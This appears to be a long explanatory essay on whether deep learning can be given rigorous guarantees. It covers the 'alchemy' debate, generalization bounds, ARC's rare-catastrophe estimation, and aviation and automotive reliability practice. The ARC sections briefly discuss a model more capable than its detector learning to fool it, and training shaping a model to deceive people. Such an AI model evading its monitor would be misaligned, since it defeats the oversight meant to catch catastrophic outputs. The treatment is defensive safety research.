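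Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leading AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also argued that theorists tend to study simple things and take up a complicated one only after it has become useful.

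LeCun also claimed that researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would end in a good solution, although the networks already worked well in many situations. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. If the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), a method that keeps moving downhill will reach the bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the same method might end in a bad one. LeCun compared the researchers who abandoned neural networks to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that they lost them somewhere else.

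Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a benchmark score goes up. They had not asked for guarantees, and they did not want the field to slow down. They also corrected an example from their talk, a network that stopped training properly after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The failure had seemed to show how fragile these methods were, but a colleague traced it to an ordinary bug. The change had rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. In two other cases the fragility was real, and adding up the same numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different solution.

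The two sides were therefore closer than the word "alchemy" suggested, since both wanted more understanding and neither wanted to ban methods that lacked theorems. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave that subject its modern theory. Cryptography supports LeCun's argument less well than the telescope does, because a bad telescope gives a visibly blurred picture, while someone who uses a bad cipher may never find out that a stranger is reading the messages. People called the Vigenère cipher indecipherable for centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863.

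### Did the demand for guarantees hold networks back?

LeCun had good reason to think that researchers gave up on neural networks too early. By 1998, a system he and his colleagues had built around such networks was reading several million bank cheques a day. But researchers had reasons besides the lack of guarantees to prefer other methods.

One reason was that competing methods worked well. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, have a convex loss, so training always finds the best solution. When LeCun and his colleagues compared methods for reading handwritten digits in 1998, the best support vector machine and a version of their best-known network each misread about 0.8 per cent. Even a researcher with no interest in proofs might have chosen support vector machines because they were easier to train.

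Computers were also slow and data sets were small. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained plain networks with the standard algorithm of the 1980s, using a graphics processor and a constant supply of distorted digits. Their error on the same task was 0.35 per cent. Two years later AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, won a contest in labelling photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Its designers trained it on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards for five or six days. Both projects relied on graphics processors and large amounts of training data, which a convergence theorem in 1998 would not have provided.

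Most researchers in the field returned to neural networks after 2012 without a new theorem to prompt them. They evidently accepted the lack of guarantees once the results were clearly better, so that lack can't have been the only reason they had stayed away. A weaker version of LeCun's claim is still plausible. Some of the improvements behind AlexNet, such as a simpler function for each artificial neuron, needed no new hardware, and a larger group of researchers might have found them sooner. The preference for theorems probably delayed the field by some years, but nobody can say how many, because slow computers would have caused much of the delay anyway.

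Because of that delay, speech recognition and photo search arrived later. If a network failed to train, the experimenter lost some time and tried again. The episode shows that requiring a theorem for every method can exclude the most capable one. People who think AI safety should demand formal guarantees can readily accept this, because they are proposing to deliberately delay some capabilities where failure would be irreversible.

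"Worked" also meant only a low error rate on test photographs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make AlexNet and other networks mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to see. The networks presumably had this flaw from the start, but the contests were not designed to find it.

### Why the classical bounds fail

The simplest PAC bound required about 44 billion examples for a network with ten million weights. By the 2000s, theorists had better bounds, which depend on how flexible a class of rules is instead of how many rules it contains. One way to measure flexibility is to give the training examples random labels and see how well the best rule in the class fits them. If no rule in the class fits random labels well, but one fits the real labels, that rule probably reflects a real pattern.

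In a 2017 paper, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, including Recht, trained image networks on correct labels and on random ones. One network had about 1.6 million weights and a training set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. With the correct labels, it learned to label every training photograph correctly and got between 86 and 89 per cent of new ones right. With random labels, it again fitted every training photograph, but got only about 10 per cent of new ones right, which is chance. A bound on the error for new photographs is the same in both cases if it is calculated only from the network's design and its training error. Because the bound must hold for the network trained on random labels, it must allow for an error of about 90 per cent, so it can't explain why the network trained on correct labels does well.

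An obvious response is to ignore the networks that fit random labels, and consider only those that training produces from real data. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that this may not be enough. In their simplest example, each input combines a faint signal, which all members of its class share, with strong noise of its own. The learned rule gives each input a score, which is positive if the rule is right. With convenient numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

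- On a training input, the signal adds 4 to the score and the noise adds 32, because the rule has partly memorised that noise. The score is 36.
- On a new input, the signal adds 4 and the noise adds about 0, because it resembles nothing the rule has memorised. The score is about 4, so the rule is right.
- On a training input with its noise reversed in sign, the signal adds 4 and the noise subtracts 32. The score is −28, so the rule is wrong.

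The rule is therefore right about nearly all new inputs but wrong about every item in the reversed training set. That set was as likely to occur as the original, since the noise is equally likely to have either sign. Most classical results are uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap between a rule's error on the data set and its error on new inputs, for almost every data set and every rule the learner might return. On the reversed set this gap is almost 100 per cent, so no such bound can be useful, even though the learner does very well. Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a trained neural network. They also found that some published bounds got worse as the training set grew, while the networks' real error fell.

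### Bounds that are better than nothing

The most successful bounds for neural networks apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network rather than the original. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the theorist chooses a probability distribution P over weights before seeing the data, and a distribution Q around the trained weights afterwards. The guarantee applies to a network that draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. It is stronger when KL(Q‖P) is smaller. This quantity measures how far Q is from P and so, roughly, how much information the weights contain about the data. If a network stays accurate when its weights are quite imprecise, Q can be broad and KL(Q‖P) is small.

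In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated such a bound for a network that sorts handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The network had about 471,000 weights, and there were m = 55,000 training examples. If q is the noisy network's error on the training data and p is its error on new data from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

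Dziugaite and Roy found a Q for which KL(Q‖P) was 5,144. With δ = 0.025, ln(m/δ) adds about 15, so the right-hand side is about 0.094. The noisy network's training error was 2.8 per cent, so q = 0.028. At p = 0.161, the left-hand side is −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094, and any larger p would break the inequality. The true error is therefore at most about 16.1 per cent. When they trained the same network on random labels, KL(Q‖P) rose to about 201,000 and the bound became useless, as it should.

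On 10,000 test digits, the noisy network's error was 3.4 per cent and the original network's was 1.8 per cent. The test result alone shows, with about the same confidence, that the noisy network's true error is below 3.8 per cent. Anyone who only wants to certify a network is therefore better off testing it on held-back data. The bound is interesting because it uses only training data and helps explain the network's success, which seems to depend on solutions that tolerate a lot of noise.

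Compression works in a similar way. A network that someone can describe in C bits is one of at most 2^C networks, however many weights it has. With m training examples, its error on new cases exceeds its training error by at most

√((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

For a language model with 124 million 16-bit weights, trained on eight million documents, the formula gives a bound of about 9.3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. If someone could compress the model to a million bits, the bound would be 0.21.

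Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds for language models of about this size in 2023. They let training change the weights only along a limited number of directions, which made the trained model easy to compress. Their bound on the model's loss was about 12 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Guessing at random among some 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, and an ordinary model of this size has a loss of between 4 and 5. In 2024 they extended the approach to models with up to 70 billion weights by counting each token as a data point. The newer bounds cover new continuations of passages already in the training text.

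Like the basic PAC bound, all of these bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, and tightening them would not remove that assumption.

### What theory can now predict

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is emerging and will resemble physics, with laws that predict averages and other broad quantities. They call it "learning mechanics" and say that this kind of work favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

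One of their examples is about the missing guarantee of convergence. Suppose training moves downhill on a simple bowl with curvature s, taking steps of size η times the slope. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 19, the factor is −0.9, so the steps overshoot the bottom but get smaller. With s = 21, the factor is −1.1, and the steps get larger. The textbook guarantee therefore requires s to stay below 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained real networks with this method, using all the data at each step, the curvature usually climbed to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above it. Training still worked, even though the guarantee no longer applied. Later work explained why. Once the steps start to overshoot, the oscillation pushes the network towards regions with lower curvature.

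Theorists have also proved that training converges for some extremely wide networks. In one much-studied limit, the weights barely move during training and the loss surface is shaped almost like a bowl. But unlike real networks, a network in this limit does not learn new internal features, and the theory often overestimates how much data is needed. So the guarantee that LeCun's opponents wanted exists for a kind of network that lacks much of what makes deep learning useful.

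Other theory helps engineers directly. A different analysis of wide networks shows how to scale the step size and initial weights so that the best step size for a small network is also nearly the best for a large one. Developers can also use scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used in training. In an influential 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, the loss was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation lowered it by about 11 per cent. Nobody can yet derive such exponents reliably from the data and the network's design. The loss is also an average over a huge amount of text, so predicting it accurately reveals little about how the model will behave in a rare and dangerous situation.

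Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is less impressed by the field's predictions, because they usually hold only in settings close to those where they were found. Newton's theory of gravity applies to both apples and the Moon, but few theories of deep learning are that general. Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in daily practice and that a first-principles account of large language models will take a long time, although they expect answers to ten major open questions within a decade. They also say that functions with a meaning for people, such as telling dogs from cats, are hard to describe mathematically, and that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to handle meaning by itself. The critic in the 2019 forum thread had the same doubt about "deception", so even a mature theory of learning might not give safety researchers the theorem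 they most want.

### Proofs built from an explanation

Even when we can't prove much about learning in general, we may be able to prove something about one trained network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) did this for small, single-layer transformers that report the largest number in a short list. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs.

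*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a program called a verifier receives the network's weights and a person's explanation of how the network works, then returns a proven minimum for the network's accuracy. The most direct proof is to ignore the explanation and run the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but a list of just four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possibilities, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

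A shorter proof has to use the explanation. For example, the network might find the largest number by giving it the most attention, then copy it to the output. The verifier can check from the weights that a larger number always gets more attention than a smaller one, and that the copying step works for each number. It then needs to consider only pairs or triples of numbers instead of whole lists. This proof is much shorter, but it usually guarantees a lower accuracy, because the explanation leaves out small effects and the verifier has to assume that they reduce accuracy as much as possible.

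Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds. Interpretability researchers can therefore use the tightness of a bound to grade an explanation, without relying on whether it sounds convincing.

The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors that have no pattern anyone can describe. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 10 points, and 20 unexplained effects each shift the lead by up to 1 point in either direction. If all 20 push the wrong way, the lead becomes −10, so the verifier can't certify the answer. But if the effects are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, they reverse the lead in fewer than one case in 10,000, so the proof fails even though the network is almost always right.

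The networks in the study were tiny, and the researchers learned nothing fundamentally new about them from the proofs. The task also had an exact specification, since everyone agrees which number in a list is largest. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could assume the unexplained effects are typical rather than the worst possible. The result would no longer be a proof, but it might be a good estimate.

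### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is trying to develop estimates of this kind. The purpose, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, is to train AI systems to avoid catastrophes that are too rare to show up in tests. If developers had a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, they could calculate the probability of a catastrophic output and train the model to reduce it. But random trials are too slow for estimating such small probabilities.

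Knowing how the system works could help. In the center's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by running the whole system at random would take about 10^18 trials, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million. Three million is only an order-of-magnitude figure, because a million trials would produce just one hit per condition on average. A hundred times as many trials would give the probability of a catastrophe to within about 17 per cent.

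The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Both the saving and the accuracy of the estimate depend on how well we understand the system.

The center's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that for every type of network there is an estimator that predicts the network's average output from its weights θ and an explanation π, which is not much longer than the list of weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

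1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it works the answer out from the network's structure.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 random samples in about the same time. The principle as stated has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The center therefore splits each input into two parts and asks for the average over one part with the other fixed at a random value. A short explanation can't list the answers for all those values.

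"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes it as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. In its example from number theory, each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If you check 100 random numbers and find 40 scores of +1 and 60 of −1, sampling would give an estimate of −0.2. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. The sample therefore changes the estimate only for the 100 numbers checked, which gives −20/2^30, or about −0.00000002. This is much better than the sampling estimate, because the true average is very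 close to zero.

The same caution can produce absurd results if the presumption is wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 for every input, but an estimator starts from an average of 0. After 100 outputs of 1, the estimator still gives an average close to 0, because it has no explanation that connects those outputs to the remaining outputs. The center expects such an explanation to exist, since a pattern that strong can't be a coincidence, and would give it to the estimator as advice. That expectation is a conjecture, and an estimate that presumes independence can be wrong, unlike a valid proof.

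According to *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, the center is dissatisfied with any algorithm if it can think of a plausible way the algorithm could fail, even before anyone has built it. The center accepts that this standard may rule out methods that would succeed because real networks have helpful structure.

### Results for random networks

ARC's earlier methods for estimating rare outputs beat simple sampling, but its researchers then moved to simpler networks that they could analyse mathematically, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. Their main result so far is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task is to estimate the average output of a given untrained MLP,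 whose weights are random, when its inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution.

For example, we can calculate the average output of a very small network without running it. Let the inputs a and b be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron receives 0.6a + 0.8b and another receives 4a − 3b, and each outputs the value it receives if positive and 0 otherwise. The values they receive are also normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Each neuron's average output is its standard deviation before the cutoff at 0, divided by √(2π), so the two averages are 0.399 and 1.995. If the network's output is twice the first neuron's output minus half the second's, its average is 0.798 − 0.997 = −0.199. Estimating this by sampling, with a standard error of 0.01, would take about 35,000 runs.

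In a deeper network, the later neurons receive inputs that are no longer exactly normal. If the layers are wide, each neuron adds up many small and nearly independent contributions, so the distribution is still close to normal. Wu and colleagues work through the network layer by layer, tracking means, variances and covariances, along with higher cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from normal. Keeping more cumulants gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

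Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth and width n, the best version of this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n, if the required error is small enough. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial to their input, which excludes the most common type, though they believe they could extend it. It also gives no minimum width for the network. They therefore tested the method on networks with the most common type of neuron, using four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

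The results for rare events matter more for safety. Sampling N times at random is almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about the same amount of arithmetic, the new method was sometimes within 30 per cent of the right answer for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. But the new method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised the program for the hardware.

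Depth is another limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant they keep. If so, with K = 3 and the width fixed, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply the error by 512. Henry (2026) tries to keep the method stable at that depth in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, an AI-assisted entry to the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge.

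### From random networks to trained ones

The theorem by Wu and colleagues is an average-case guarantee over networks with random weights. Training makes a network very unlike a typical random one, so the theorem does not cover any network that people use. In a trained network, a few higher cumulants may matter a great deal, and the estimator would need information about which ones to track. The center hopes to produce this information during training, updating it each time the weights change. It argues that this might take about as much computing power as the training itself, doubling the total computation, and considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

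Cryptography gives a reason to build up the advice during training instead of looking for it afterwards. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would be hopeless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that watching the structure form avoids this problem, but an outside inspector who receives only the finished weights could not do this.

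An estimator also needs a description of the inputs a system will receive, and nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask for help with homework. According to the same account, developers have to learn this from samples, which is safe because nothing has shaped nature to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. That is reasonable for homework questions, but less so for inputs from people who are trying to break the system.

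The catastrophe detector is another weak point, because a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. The center would like to recognise outputs that look good for the wrong reasons by comparing how the model produced them with how it usually produces good ones. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the center has mostly set it aside.

For now, its researchers are concentrating on how to describe the structure that training creates and how an estimator should use that description. According to the personal account, they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Its author thinks good toy examples would be a major success, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

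## Bridges, aircraft and cars: how engineers justify confidence

Engineers have long dealt with failures too rare to show up in tests, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to solve the same problem for AI. Both sides of the forum debate cited engineering in their favour, but they disagreed about what engineers do.

### Would a proof have covered resonance?

The two researchers who argued about sandwiches also argued about bridges. A bridge, like a playground swing, has a natural frequency, and a modest force that repeats at that frequency can build up a large motion, an effect called resonance. In 1831 a suspension bridge at Broughton, near Manchester, collapsed while soldiers were marching across it in step. The sceptic about proofs asked what a theorist could have proved before engineers knew about resonance. Bridges did fall because of it, so a theorist could have proved them safe only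 by assuming something false about the forces on them.

The defender of theory replied that a proof can cover resonance without mentioning it. If someone proves that a bridge stays up under any force up to a stated size and within a stated range of frequencies, resonance can't bring it down as long as the real forces stay within those limits.

For example, a steady force F moves a weight on a spring a certain distance. If a force of the same strength pushes back and forth at the natural frequency, and the damping ratio is 0.01, the weight eventually moves 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 times as far. A theorist who considered only steady loads would underestimate the movement by a factor of 50. The theorist could avoid this error, even without knowing about resonance, by calculating how far any force no stronger than F could move the weight, whatever its timing, which gives a factor of about 64.

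The defender is right about the logic, but whether the proof applies depends on its assumption about the forces. The engineers of London's Millennium footbridge, which opened in June 2000, knew about resonance. But when the deck swayed slightly, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the deck further. The sideways force grew with the movement, so a limit based on people walking on solid ground would have been too low. A proof that assumed this limit could have been valid and still not have applied to the bridge. The bridge closed after two days and reopened in 2002 with dampers.

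### Understanding, tests and safety factors

In the 2019 thread, the critic of the empirical claim said that engineers get their confidence mostly from extensive testing, such as crash tests for cars and wind tunnels for rockets. The believer knew of no field that works this way, and said that engineers design a product to be safe using principles they understand. Tests then catch simple mistakes, such as confusing metric and imperial units, or a phenomenon everyone has missed, such as the effect of wind on a bridge. Engineers also leave room for error with a safety factor, for instance by making a beam twice as strong as necessary. The believer argued that AI developers can't add a safety factor because they don't know which number to double.

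Aircraft wings fit parts of both accounts. US and European rules require a wing to survive 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. Designers calculate its strength, and the manufacturer then bends a full-size wing until it breaks. In February 2006 Airbus's test wing for the A380 broke at about 1.45 times the largest expected load, and Airbus reinforced the design. The calculation was only about 3 per cent out, but Airbus needed the test to find the shortfall.

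Safety factors also depend on understanding, because increasing one doesn't always make a structure safer. Suppose a footbridge vibrates 1.4 times a second. Doubling its stiffness without changing its mass raises this to 1.98, close to the usual walking pace of two steps a second. The believer's claim that AI has no comparable number to increase is slightly too strong. KataGo's users could increase the number of simulations per move, but even after a very large increase it still lost most games to the adversary.

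Analysis matters more when a failed test would be a disaster. In an older forum discussion, a commenter argued that designs called "provably safe" usually aren't, and that people made electricity and nuclear power usable through careful experiments, redundancy and limits on damage. Others replied that humanity can survive a car crash but might not survive an AI failure. They pointed out that physicists used theory rather than a test to rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. The commenter answered that the physicists could do this only because they already had a working design and results from smaller experiments.

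Such calculations can also go wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in its fuel would hardly react.

### What a clean test record can establish

As in the derivation of the PAC bound, a system that fails with probability p in each independent trial has a chance of (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small, of getting through n trials without failing. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

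e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

Aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Their guidance derives this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once per million hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate among roughly 100 possible failures in an aircraft leaves one per billion hours for each. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion test hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

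In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA made a similar calculation for software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, it would take 114 years on average to see one failure. They assumed that the chance of failure per input is constant and that the test inputs resemble those in actual flight.

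They also asked whether developers could fix each bug as they found it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program, which reduced its failure rate to 0.08 per cent of inputs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing can establish very low failure rates for systems that rarely have to act. By Butler and Finelli's figures, 16 days of testing would be enough for software that receives one input a month, if testers could check ten inputs a second. But flight control software handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than normal use.

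*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers evidence from testing, redundancy and good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the combined evidence often falls short of what is needed by several orders of magnitude. Society can then do without the system or use it with limited confidence. It can also openly accept a lower standard, which they regarded as a political decision about risk.

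Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges its results could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on how much dependability anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

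### Counting miles

Car crashes are much more common than airliner crashes, but the same arithmetic makes it hard to show by testing that a self-driving car is safe. US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

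A real fleet would cause some deaths, so demonstrating its safety would take more driving. If its true fatality rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating an improvement, which would take the same fleet 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet matches the reported human injury rate.

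By September 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. That is plenty for comparing injury rates with those of human drivers, but less than half of the 275 million fatality-free miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than human drivers'. Waymo could collect so many miles only by putting its cars into public service, so most of the evidence arrived after the deployment decision it was supposed to inform.

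These figures also assume that future driving will resemble the test driving. Miles driven in sunny Phoenix are weak evidence of how a car will handle snow in Boston, and a software update may introduce new faults. Kalra and Paddock contrast road testing with airbag testing, which engineers can do in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the conditions an airbag will face.

Meeting existing rules does not show that a self-driving car is safe. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that one could meet every US federal vehicle safety standard and still drive straight into a wall. According to the research organisation RAND, a road test would show that the car has basic driving skills but not how often it will crash. Developers can add simulations and proofs of narrower facts, such as what following distance is safe, but Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain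 when the cars went on sale.

### How aviation fills the gap

Aviation authorities approve software without evidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. They ask manufacturers to calculate failure rates for parts that wear out, and deal with design errors mainly by regulating how developers work. The usual standard, DO-178C (2011), sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause and sets 71 objectives for the highest level. Developers must trace code back to requirements, and people who did not write the code must check much of the work.

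At the highest level, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if the wheels are up and either the aircraft is low or its flaps are out. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough.

None of this produces a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

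Littlewood and Strigini were unimpressed by the aviation approach, which they summarised as requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting weaker evidence because nobody can demonstrate that rate. They found little data on how much the recommended practices help, or on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They suggested treating good practice as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults. An engineer might reasonably be 99 per cent sure of that without being able to defend any particular failure rate.

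Redundancy works well against physical faults because parts with separate casings and power supplies fail more or less independently. Developers can try this with software by having three teams write the same program and using the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli considered three programs that each run once a second and get one input in a million wrong. The majority will be wrong about once in 100 million hours if the programs' errors are independent, but the chance of failure could be as high as about 1 per cent per hour if the errors coincide.

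In practice the errors are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, presumably because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. The same worry applies when developers use one AI model to check another, since both may have learned from much of the same text.

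Tests of low-reliability programs can reveal this dependence, but they can't show that highly reliable programs are free of it. In an example from Butler and Finelli, shared failures occur once in ten million hours, so a century of testing would probably not produce one.

The software may not have to be so reliable. Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that other safeguards stop many software failures from becoming accidents, and that manufacturers repair faults once they appear. Suppose a fleet's software has ten dangerous faults, the manufacturer fixes each after its first failure, and one failure in 100 causes an accident. The expected number of accidents is then at most 0.1. Over 100 million flight hours, that is at most one accident per billion hours, although no test before the first flight could have shown that the rate would be this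 low.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this reasoning can fail. Its software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. A crash in October 2018 revealed the fault, but a second followed less than five months later, before Boeing had released a fix. The two crashes killed 346 people. The software met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented them.

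Aviation does use formal methods, usually for properties that people can state exactly. In 2003 a program called Astrée proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. They add that accurate reliability analysis also requires a design with few interacting parts.

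### Verifying a collision-avoidance network

Neural networks are a poor fit for DO-178C, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The best-known attempt to verify networks for aviation concerns ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of over two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five options: continue ("clear of conflict"), or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

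Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the rule of three would only show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than one encounter in 500,000. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead tried to prove facts about every input in a given range.

Each network has 300 neurons that output what they receive if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which case applies to each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve. To prove a property, the verifier searches for an input that violates it. If it rules out every case, the property holds.

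For example, a network might have two such neurons, which receive x and −x, and an output that adds their results. Checking two cases proves that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1. The output is x when x is positive or zero and −x when x is negative, and both are at most 1 in this range.

With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of them by leaving each neuron's case undecided for as long as possible. It also calculates limits on each neuron's input, which often show which case applies without having to try both. Once it had split about 10 per cent of the neurons into cases, the limits frequently determined the rest. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and some checks never finished.

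| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Two properties: in certain cases with the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
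| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. So an expert had to judge both whether the property was true and whether it was worth requiring.

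Reluplex's proofs could also be wrong, because it rounded numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues took precautions against rounding errors but acknowledge that these did not guarantee a correct result. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later used rounding errors to fool image networks that other verifiers had certified.

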